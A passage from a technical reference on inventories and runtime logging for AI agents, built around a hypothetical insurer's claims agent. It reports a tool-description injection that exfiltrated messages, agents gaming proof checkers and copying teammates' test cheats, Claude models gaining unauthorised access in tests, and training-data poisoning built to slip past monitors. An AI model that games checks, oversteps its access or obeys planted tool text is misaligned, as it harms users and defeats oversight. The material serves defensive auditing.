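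A second model is still worth having even in the shared region, because an agent with one model would lose 5.8 hours. But Northmere could recover most of the remaining difference by moving one of the models to another region, and it would know to do so only if its inventory recorded where each model runs. The two models may have different names, developers and contracts, so nobody would learn from the invoices that they share a region.

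The inventory does not supply the percentages. The G7 list has a place for a supplier's uptime, but Northmere would do better to measure how often its own requests succeed. When a provider doesn't disclose which region handles a request, the inventory should mark the location as unknown, and Northmere should not assume the models are independent.

Switching also takes time. If the model has four separate outages a month, and Northmere needs 15 minutes each time to notice and switch, the agent loses roughly another hour. This would raise the loss with two independent models from 1.5 hours to about 2.5.

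Monthly averages can also hide long outages, which matter most to a recovery plan. A loss of 5.1 hours a month is about 61 hours a year. That would be a nuisance if spread over dozens of short failures, but a single outage of that length would exceed Northmere's one-day recovery objective and come close to its three-day limit.

### Why a listed alternative is not yet a replacement

All these figures assume that the other model can take over at once. An inventory can name an alternative, but making it work in the agent is a separate job. Northmere's engineers would have to:

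1. Rewrite the system prompt for the new model and check that it still follows the instructions, including the one to ask for approval of large payments.
2. Adapt the connections to tools, since models differ in how they request an action and how reliably they fill in the details.
3. Run both models on past claims and examine the cases where they disagree.
4. Repeat the security tests. If the old model resisted 300 planted instructions, this says nothing about the new one.
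5. Check the new provider's terms, because it will receive customers' claims.
6. Rehearse the switch and time it.

Research on prompts supports the first three steps. Sclar, Choi and colleagues found in 2023 that small formatting changes, such as to spacing and punctuation, could change one model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. Formats that worked well with one model did not reliably work well with another. Newer models cope better with such changes, so the figure is probably out of date, but a prompt tuned to one model may still perform worse on its replacement.

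Even an update to the same product can break the software around it. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared two versions of GPT-4. The share of its answers to programming problems that ran without editing fell from 52 percent in March to 10 percent in June, mainly because the June version put formatting marks around its code. A person would have ignored the marks, but a program that ran the answers directly would have failed.

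The Pentagon's experience also shows that switching to an alternative can take time even when others are available. In February Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other suppliers. In June it was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI to replace Claude on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). The full removal took about seven months, and some of that time went on paperwork rather than engineering. The Air Force, for example, issued its own order only on 21 May, seven weeks after Davies' second memo. The seven months therefore indicate how long an organisation may need, but not how long the technical work takes.

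Accounts of the result come mainly from people who wanted the change to succeed. Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic for the department, said that Maven's users much preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than either. Shyam Sankar, technology chief at Palantir, which sells the system, said that replacing Claude had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). They may well be right, but there appear to be no public test results from before and after the switch, and no public cost figure.

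An unnamed official told Vincent that, with Claude at home, they could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official blamed the government's GenAI.mil platform, which did not let them build agents or connect the AI to their email. The comparison is therefore more about tools than models. An organisation can replace a model with an equally good one and still lose much of the benefit if the new model cannot connect to the same tools.

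Northmere can at least estimate whether a tested alternative is worth its cost. Suppose keeping one ready costs €2,000 a month in engineering and testing, and each hour without the agent costs €400. A second model saves about 3.6 hours of outages a month, worth €1,440, which does not cover the cost. Now suppose there is also a 5 percent chance each year that the main model disappears without notice, and that preparing a replacement from scratch would take three weeks:

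Expected monthly loss = 0.05 × 21 days × 24 hours × €400 / 12 = €840

The total benefit is then €2,280 a month, which makes the alternative barely worth having. It would not be worth having if the chance of sudden withdrawal were 3 percent. Before 2026, a company might reasonably have put that chance close to zero. The Pentagon case is one reason to put it higher, at least for companies that sell to governments.

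### The EU's rules for financial companies

Northmere may not be able to decide this on cost alone. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, most insurers and other financial companies since 17 January 2025. It requires them to carry out business impact analyses that account for their dependence on outside suppliers, and to set recovery times for each function. DORA was not written with agents in mind, but it covers digital services in general, including hosted AI models.

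Each company must keep a register of all its contracts for digital services and make it available to regulators. Using the EU's standard templates, the company records which business function each service supports, how soon that function must recover, how hard the supplier would be to replace, whether there is an exit plan, and whether it has identified an alternative supplier. For critical or important functions, which would probably include paying claims, the register must also include the chain of subcontractors that underpins the service.

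Before signing a contract for such a function, a company has to consider concentration risk. DORA describes two forms of it: relying on a supplier that would be hard to replace, and having several contracts with the same supplier or with closely connected ones. A check of only the names on the contracts could easily miss that two models from different developers run on the same cloud company's computers. The subcontractor entries help expose this connection, provided the suppliers disclose it.

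DORA also requires exit plans for these functions. A company must be able to leave a supplier without interrupting its business or harming its customers, and must test the plan sufficiently and review it periodically. The contract must provide a transition period in which the supplier keeps the service running. That period would help Northmere if a provider ended the contract, but much less if the provider went bankrupt or a government ordered an immediate stop.

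Compiling the registers has proved difficult. In a 2024 trial run, the EU's financial supervisors analysed nearly 1,000 of them, and only 6.5 percent passed every data-quality check. Half of the rest failed fewer than five of the 116 checks, so many of the errors may have been minor. But these companies were listing suppliers they had contracts with, which is much easier than listing the components inside those suppliers' products.

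In November 2025, EU supervisors named 19 suppliers as critical to the financial sector, placing them under direct oversight. The list included Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but no company whose main business is developing AI models. If a bank uses such a developer's model through one of those cloud companies, the supervisors oversee the cloud company but not the developer.

The register is a record of contracts, so it does not replace a component inventory. If regulators excluded a model's developer, the register might show only that Northmere buys "AI services" from a cloud company. Northmere could add the contract's reference number to each hosted component in its inventory. It could then use the developer's name to find the affected agents, and then their contracts, recovery times and exit plans in the register.

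## What an inventory cannot show about a running agent

Northmere's inventory describes the claims agent as engineers found it on 1 December 2026. The agent keeps changing, so the record slowly becomes outdated. Even an accurate, up-to-date record would not show what the agent will do with a particular claim, because that also depends on the claim itself, the model's other inputs, and chance. More frequent scans help keep the entries current, but Northmere can learn how the agent behaves only by testing it and watching it work.

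### How the record goes out of date

Drift often starts outside the company that owns the agent. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and kept the name. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI said it had not announced the update beforehand because it expected the change to be subtle. An inventory entry for ChatGPT that read "GPT-4o" would have been accurate both before and after the update, so it would not have shown the change.

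OpenAI knew what had gone into the update. It had combined several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and each had looked beneficial by itself. Automated tests and trials with users gave good results, although some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off. OpenAI did not foresee the effect even with complete records, so a customer with only a list of components could not have been expected to.

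Recording a dated model version, as Northmere does, gives some protection because providers generally promise not to change such versions before retiring them. But a provider can still change the filters and other software around the model, so Northmere should keep running the tests for altered or substituted models.

Tools can also change unnoticed. When the claims agent connects to the repair-price server, the server sends the current descriptions of its tools, and the model treats them as guidance. In April 2025 the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated how an attacker could exploit this. Its test server first offered a harmless tool that returned a random fact. After the user approved the tool, the server replaced the description with one containing hidden instructions about a separate WhatsApp tool, and the agent sent the user's message history to the attacker. The list of installed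 servers did not change.

An agent's memory changes with use, usually as its designers intended. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents that were trying to prove theorems. One found that redefining a theorem's symbols turned an unproved conjecture into a trivially true statement without altering its text. The automatic checker accepted the result. The agent saved the trick in its memory for future runs, and the platform added every accepted proof to a library that the other agents consulted. Soon the group had "solved" all 34 remaining problems. The trick spread through stored text, without any new model or tool. An inventory could list the memory and the library as components, but their recorded hashes would have gone out of date almost at once.

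Some agents also start other agents to share the work. The model writes each helper's instructions at run time, so no employee has read them and no inventory contains their hash. A helper may also finish before the next scan, like the five-second test agent that Agent Detector missed. An owner can't list helpers in advance but can record which agents may start others, how many, and with which credentials, and the logs should record which helpers actually ran.

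The agent's environment can also differ from its documentation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests built by an outside partner. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the test environment to the open internet. An inventory copied from the test's documentation would have contained the same mistake, but a log of network connections could have revealed it.

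An inventory can soon be out of date even if each component rarely changes. Suppose an agent uses ten remote services and each has a 5 percent chance of changing in a given week. The chance that none of them has changed is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent, after one week and only 13 percent after four. An inventory updated monthly would usually contain an error by the next update, though often a trivial one.

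### Identical agents, different conduct

Even if Northmere had a perfect inventory at every moment, the same parts would still produce different results, because a hosted model normally picks its words partly at random. If this randomness made the agent misread one claim in 1,000, Northmere would see about two such errors a week at 300 claims a day, with no change in the inventory.

Context can have a much larger effect. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on whether agents copy one another's cheating. The experiments used 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round in which it submitted work. Each agent had to write a program that passed a set of tests, but one test expected a wrong answer, so a correct program would fail it. The instructions forbade tailoring the program to the tests and told the agent to stop and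 explain if it could not complete the task. An agent could cheat by, for example, writing code that returned the wrong answer only for that test.

In Vaid's experiment, 7 percent of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams and gave them a shared file of their teammates' earlier submissions, which an automatic check had labelled accepted or rejected. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

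The teams in that experiment had produced the cheats themselves, so part of the gap may reflect problems on which cheating was easier. A later experiment avoided this by planting cheats in the file. It tested three OpenAI models:

| Model | Cheated with no accepted cheat in the file | Cheated with one | Cheated with three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
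| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The cheating rate was 44 percent for gpt-5.6-luna teams and 7 percent for agents working alone, and one sentence in the team instructions probably explains most of the difference. The instructions normally said that the system labels code as accepted if it passes the visible tests, which agents apparently took as permission to cheat. In a separate comparison, agents cheated in 30 of 68 cases with that sentence and 4 of 68 without it.

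Rejecting a cheat did not stop other agents from copying it. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them also cheated. Seeing a cheat also affected how agents handled new problems. Within the same conversation, 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on the next problem, compared with 32 percent of those that started with an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, the rate fell from 70 to 39 percent. Restarting an agent can therefore change its behaviour considerably without changing any entry in its inventory.

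An inventory would capture little of this. A hash of the prompt would show that someone had added a sentence, but not that the sentence might raise cheating more than sevenfold. The shared file would probably appear as one data component, and its entry would be the same whether the file held honest work or a cheat marked "accepted".

The model's name is more informative. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where an accepted cheat was in view. But Vaid cites another 2026 study, by Hu and colleagues, in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. A buyer therefore cannot assume a model that behaves well in one setting will do so in another.

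About four-fifths of the agents in Vaid's experiments used gpt-5.6-luna, every task was a programming problem, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The evidence from real incidents is less clear. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes agents that seem to have picked up bad behaviour from a shared message board, but cautions that agents probably found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat. Nobody has shown that an insurer's agents would copy an overpayment because someone had marked it "approved", but Northmere should test for this before letting its agents share notes on settled claims.

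### Training data that passes inspection

An inventory can name the datasets behind a model and record that their supplier screened them. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, tested how much reassurance such screening offers. They had Claude write training examples intended to make a small experimental model misaligned, so that it would behave in harmful ways its developers did not want. The examples also had to pass an automatic monitor similar to those Anthropic uses when training its own models. Claude could practise against the monitor and succeeded after enough attempts, mostly by hiding the bad behaviour in fiction and role-play.

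The game deliberately favoured the attacker. An outside attacker would not normally be able to practise against a company's monitor, and Anthropic uses other defences as well. The result still limits what a buyer can infer from a dataset entry marked "screened". Even if the data did pass a check, the buyer would need to test the finished model to find out what it had learned.

Sometimes the data is harmless until someone combines it with other data. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told one copy of a small model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German. They then had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, none containing German words, in response to requests from a user called Michael. When they trained another copy of the model on these lists alone, it never answered in German.

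They then added 100,000 similar lists that the original model had written for other users without the German instruction. After training on the mixture, the model answered in German 72 percent of the time when a question mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Extra training on the 5,000 lists alone did not produce this result, so it depended on adding the clean lists.

The likely explanation is that the clean lists provide a contrast. In the poisoned lists, the task (continuing a series of numbers) and the name Michael always appear together, so training cannot separate their effects and mostly links the German habit to the task. The clean lists show the same task without the habit, which leaves the name as the best predictor. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple formula for the share of the habit that the new model picks up:

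*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q* × *n*꜀))

Here *n*ₚ and *n*꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* represent how hard it is for training to link the habit to the task and to the name. With values of 50 and 1,500 for these constants, the 5,000 poisoned lists alone give an *L* of about 3 percent. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean lists raises it to 76 percent, while adding the same amount of unrelated data (*q* = 0) leaves it at 3 percent. The constants were chosen to show the shape of the effect, so the closeness of 76 percent to the measured 72 percent does not test the formula.

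A similar experiment produced more worrying behaviour. The poisoned examples showed an assistant gaming the criteria for a task, under a prompt that told it to care only about passing the grading script. After training on these examples alone, 6.7 percent of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned under that prompt, up from 4.3 percent before. When only a fifth of the training examples were poisoned and the rest clean, the figure was 15.7 percent. The model trained on this mix gave misaligned answers only 4.5 percent of the time under an ordinary prompt, so a tester who used only ordinary prompts would probably have noticed nothing.

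Clarke and colleagues worked mainly with two small language models and data they had designed themselves, and they did not test the effect in the initial training of a large model. Even so, their results undermine the use of an inventory to approve training data one dataset at a time. Suppose Northmere trained its own fraud model on data from two suppliers, each of which had tested its dataset separately and found no ill effects. Both reports could be correct, and the model could still learn something harmful from the mixture, just as an agent can be unacceptable even when each of its parts is acceptable.

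If researchers later found a hidden pattern in one supplier's data, Northmere could still use the list to find which models had used that data. To judge the risk, Northmere would also need to know how much of the mixture came from each supplier and whether one supplier's examples had a distinctive feature, such as a name or a template. When Clarke and colleagues removed the names from the number lists, the German answers disappeared in all nine versions of the experiment they tried. They suggest removing such features before mixing data from different sources, but have not tested this as a defence.

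### Tying each action to an inventory version

Nobody can infer an agent's behaviour from its components, so the owner has to record the behaviour itself. A useful log contains an entry for every model call, tool call and approval. Each entry needs the time, its own identifier, the identifier of the entry that led to it, and the version of the inventory in force at that moment. It also needs to use the same component names as the inventory, so that an investigator can quickly match the two records.

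A model-call entry should include the model name the provider returned, the hash of the prompt, and the documents and tool results the model received. A tool-call entry adds the hash of the tool's description, the inputs, the result and the credential used. An approval entry records who approved what, and what information was on that person's screen.

The same data lets a program compare the declared agent with the observed one:

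| Declared in the inventory | Source of the observed value | What a difference might mean |
|---|---|---|
| Model name and dated version | The name the provider returns with each response | The provider used a fallback or changed what the name refers to |
| Tool descriptions | The text each server sends when the agent connects | The supplier reworded a tool or added one |
| System prompt | The text the agent sends to the model | Someone edited the prompt without a release |
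| Permissions | Current settings at the bank and in the databases | An administrator widened the agent's access |
| Outside services | Connections through the company's network | The agent uses a service that nobody listed |
| Helper agents | New sessions and the credentials they use | An agent started others outside the rules |

This goes further than AgentRiskBOM's software, which found every change between two declared records but did not examine a running agent. But this still relies on some outside statements, such as the returned model name, which is only the provider's label.

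Some differences are normal. The document store changes whenever a customer sends a letter, so people would soon ignore a program that raised an alarm each time. Northmere could check who can write to the store instead of checking its contents. A new tool description or a wider permission deserves a stricter response, such as suspending payments until someone has reviewed the change.

Northmere should store the declared and observed versions of the inventory separately and let a named person approve any update of the declared version to match the observed one. If the program updated the inventory automatically whenever it found a difference, the record would stay current, but an attacker's change would also become the official version.

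### Tracing one payment

Suppose that on 4 December a supervisor at Northmere notices a payment of €480 for a television with a cracked stand, a repair that should cost about €120. The log contains these entries, all under inventory version 58:

| Time | Entry | Details |
|---|---|---|
| 14:31:02 | Tool call 1 | Policy-lookup server 1.8.2; the policy covers the television |
| 14:31:05 | Tool call 2 | Repair-price server; repair €120, replacement €480; description hash begins 7c1e |
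| 14:31:09 | Model call 3 | Hosted model, expected version; prompt hash matches; received both results; requested a payment of €480 |
| 14:31:10 | Approval check 4 | Below €500, so no approval needed |
| 14:31:11 | Tool call 5 | €480 paid from the claims account with the limited credential |

An engineer can work backwards from the payment:

1. Tool call 5 contains the identifier of model call 3, which requested the money. The credential worked as intended, since the amount was under its limit.
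2. The model version and prompt hash in model call 3 match inventory version 58. The engineer therefore turns to what the model had read.
3. The model had received two prices from the repair-price server and chosen the higher one.
4. The description hash in tool call 2 begins 7c1e, but the hash in the inventory begins a93b. The supplier has changed the description since 1 December.
5. Northmere saved the text of both descriptions. The old one advised using the repair price whenever there was one, and the new one recommends replacing televisions.
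6. The inventory entry for the server gives the supplier's name and contract, so the engineer knows whom to ask about the change.

The supplier may have had a good reason for the new wording, and there was no attack. Northmere's nightly comparison would have detected the change at 2 a.m. the next day, whereas a comparison each time the agent connected would have detected it before the payment.

The engineer now has a plausible explanation but no proof, because the agent might have requested €480 with the old description too. To test this, the engineer can rerun the claim 20 times with each description, keeping everything else the same and the payment function switched off. If the agent nearly always requests €120 with the old description and €480 with the new one, the description is very probably the cause. The engineer can then search the log for hash 7c1e to find every other payment that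 Northmere should check.

The inventory alone would have identified the repair-price server as one of several components that could have influenced the payment, and without the inventory, there would have been nothing to compare the unfamiliar hash in the log against.

### The "agentic AIBOM" proposal

*SBOMs into Agentic AIBOMs* (Radanliev, Maple and colleagues, March 2026) proposes inventories that update themselves while software runs. The paper describes three programs that it calls agents, but all three follow fixed rules, so they are not AI agents of the kind this reference covers. One is called MCP, short for Model-Container Profiler, and is unrelated to the Model Context Protocol.

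The profiler lists the installed software before a job starts. If it estimates that the list is less than 95 percent complete, it looks for the missing packages by loading software in an isolated environment. A second program detects libraries that the job loads as it runs. A third looks up known flaws in those libraries and writes a VEX statement for each flaw, based partly on whether the faulty code ran and whether the environment would block an attack. The system takes snapshots at the start, in the middle and just before the job writes its output, then merges them into one record.

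It also computes a single hash from the SBOM, the script, the settings and the output. An auditor can use the hash to check that a particular result came with a particular software record. The claims agent's log needs a similar link between each payment and an inventory version.

Radanliev and colleagues tested the system on data-analysis jobs in R and Python, such as anonymising records and fitting statistical models. They ran each job again from its stored record and compared the results with those of three existing tools for reproducing research:

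| | Agentic AIBOM | ReproZip | SciUnit | ProvStore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output identical to the last byte | 96.4% | 72.1% | 68.5% | 22.6% |
| Output the same within a small tolerance | 98.6% | 89.3% | 91.2% | 57.8% |
| Software environment restored | 100% | 94.7% | 71.4% | 18.3% |
| Extra processor use | About 4% | About 12% | About 5% | About 2% |

These are good results for reproducing an analysis, with modest overhead. However, they cover only software dependencies. No job in the benchmark involved a language model that chose its own actions, so the results don't measure how AI agents behave. The required fields for a component are those of an ordinary software package, and none of them records a prompt, a tool description or a spending limit. The system could detect an unexpected library loaded by Northmere's local policy-lookup server, but it would have missed the new description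 from the repair-price server, because no package on Northmere's machines had changed.

The system gave the same VEX result for each flaw every time a job was rerun, which shows that its results are consistent but not that they are correct. It can also mark a product "not affected" because the faulty code did not run during the job. That is reasonable for a script that does the same thing each time, but not for an agent that writes and runs its own code.

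Radanliev and colleagues also switched off each program in turn to see what the system lost. Without the program that watches running jobs, for example, the system missed libraries that loaded late. They conclude that ordinary automation could not replace their agents. The test shows that something has to watch the job while it runs, but a conventional monitoring program with the same rules could presumably do this just as well.

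### What runtime records cost and miss

A full record of the claims agent's model calls would be the most useful log but also the most intrusive, because it would contain customers' letters, photographs and medical details, creating a second copy of the company's most sensitive data. Northmere could log a reference to each document instead of its text, but an investigator would then depend on the document store having kept the right version. Access rules also help. In Radanliev and colleagues' design, ordinary reviewers see a redacted record, security auditors see the full one, and opening it requires two people's authorisation.

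Deleting logs early protects privacy but can destroy evidence. The EU's AI Act will require the providers and users of high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. One of the four incidents that Anthropic investigated took place in January 2026 and became known only in August, so a company that deleted its logs after six months could have lost the evidence. Northmere might keep hashes, times and component names for a year or more and delete the text of claims much sooner.

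Storage is rarely the main expense. If each of the 300 daily claims requires 12 model calls of 80 kilobytes each, a year's log takes up about 105 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop. But a person reading one call per minute would need 60 hours to get through a single day's log.

Companies therefore use software to do most of the reading, and it can miss things. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought Claude might have had internet access, and found three incidents. A fourth was in a set of transcripts that the search had left out, which also turned out to involve internet access. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A simple scan for signs such as public internet addresses picked out 9.2 million, about 2 percent, for Claude to review. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

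Other events never reach the log. Northmere can record what it sends to the repair-price server and what comes back, but not what the supplier does with the photographs. If the agent writes its own log, an attacker who controls the agent can leave entries out. A gateway between the agent and its tools can keep a separate record, provided the agent cannot reach the tools any other way. The gateway then becomes an attractive target, as LiteLLM did.

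Logging a random tenth of all calls to save space would also be a mistake, because most investigations need the whole chain of linked calls, and a chain of three would be fully logged only once in 1,000 times. Logging every call for a tenth of the claims takes the same space and keeps those claims traceable.

Even with a complete log, someone still has to decide whether an action was right. Every entry for the €480 payment was accurate, and the payment broke no rule that a program could check. The supervisor noticed it because they knew roughly what a television stand costs. Similarly, the theorem-proving agents' logs would have shown a series of accepted proofs.

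Software can help judge misconduct once someone has defined it precisely, though this takes work. In Vaid's first experiment, 22 percent of the submissions that an automatic detector flagged as cheating were not cheating. After revisions, at least 99 percent of its flags were correct in the next six experiments, but only for one narrow kind of cheating in one kind of task. The agent's own explanation can't be relied on instead, because a model's written reasoning can leave out what caused its behaviour, as Vaid notes.

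Approval entries can also be misread. If a clerk approves 200 payments in an hour, the log will contain 200 valid approvals, but the clerk can hardly have read each claim in 18 seconds.
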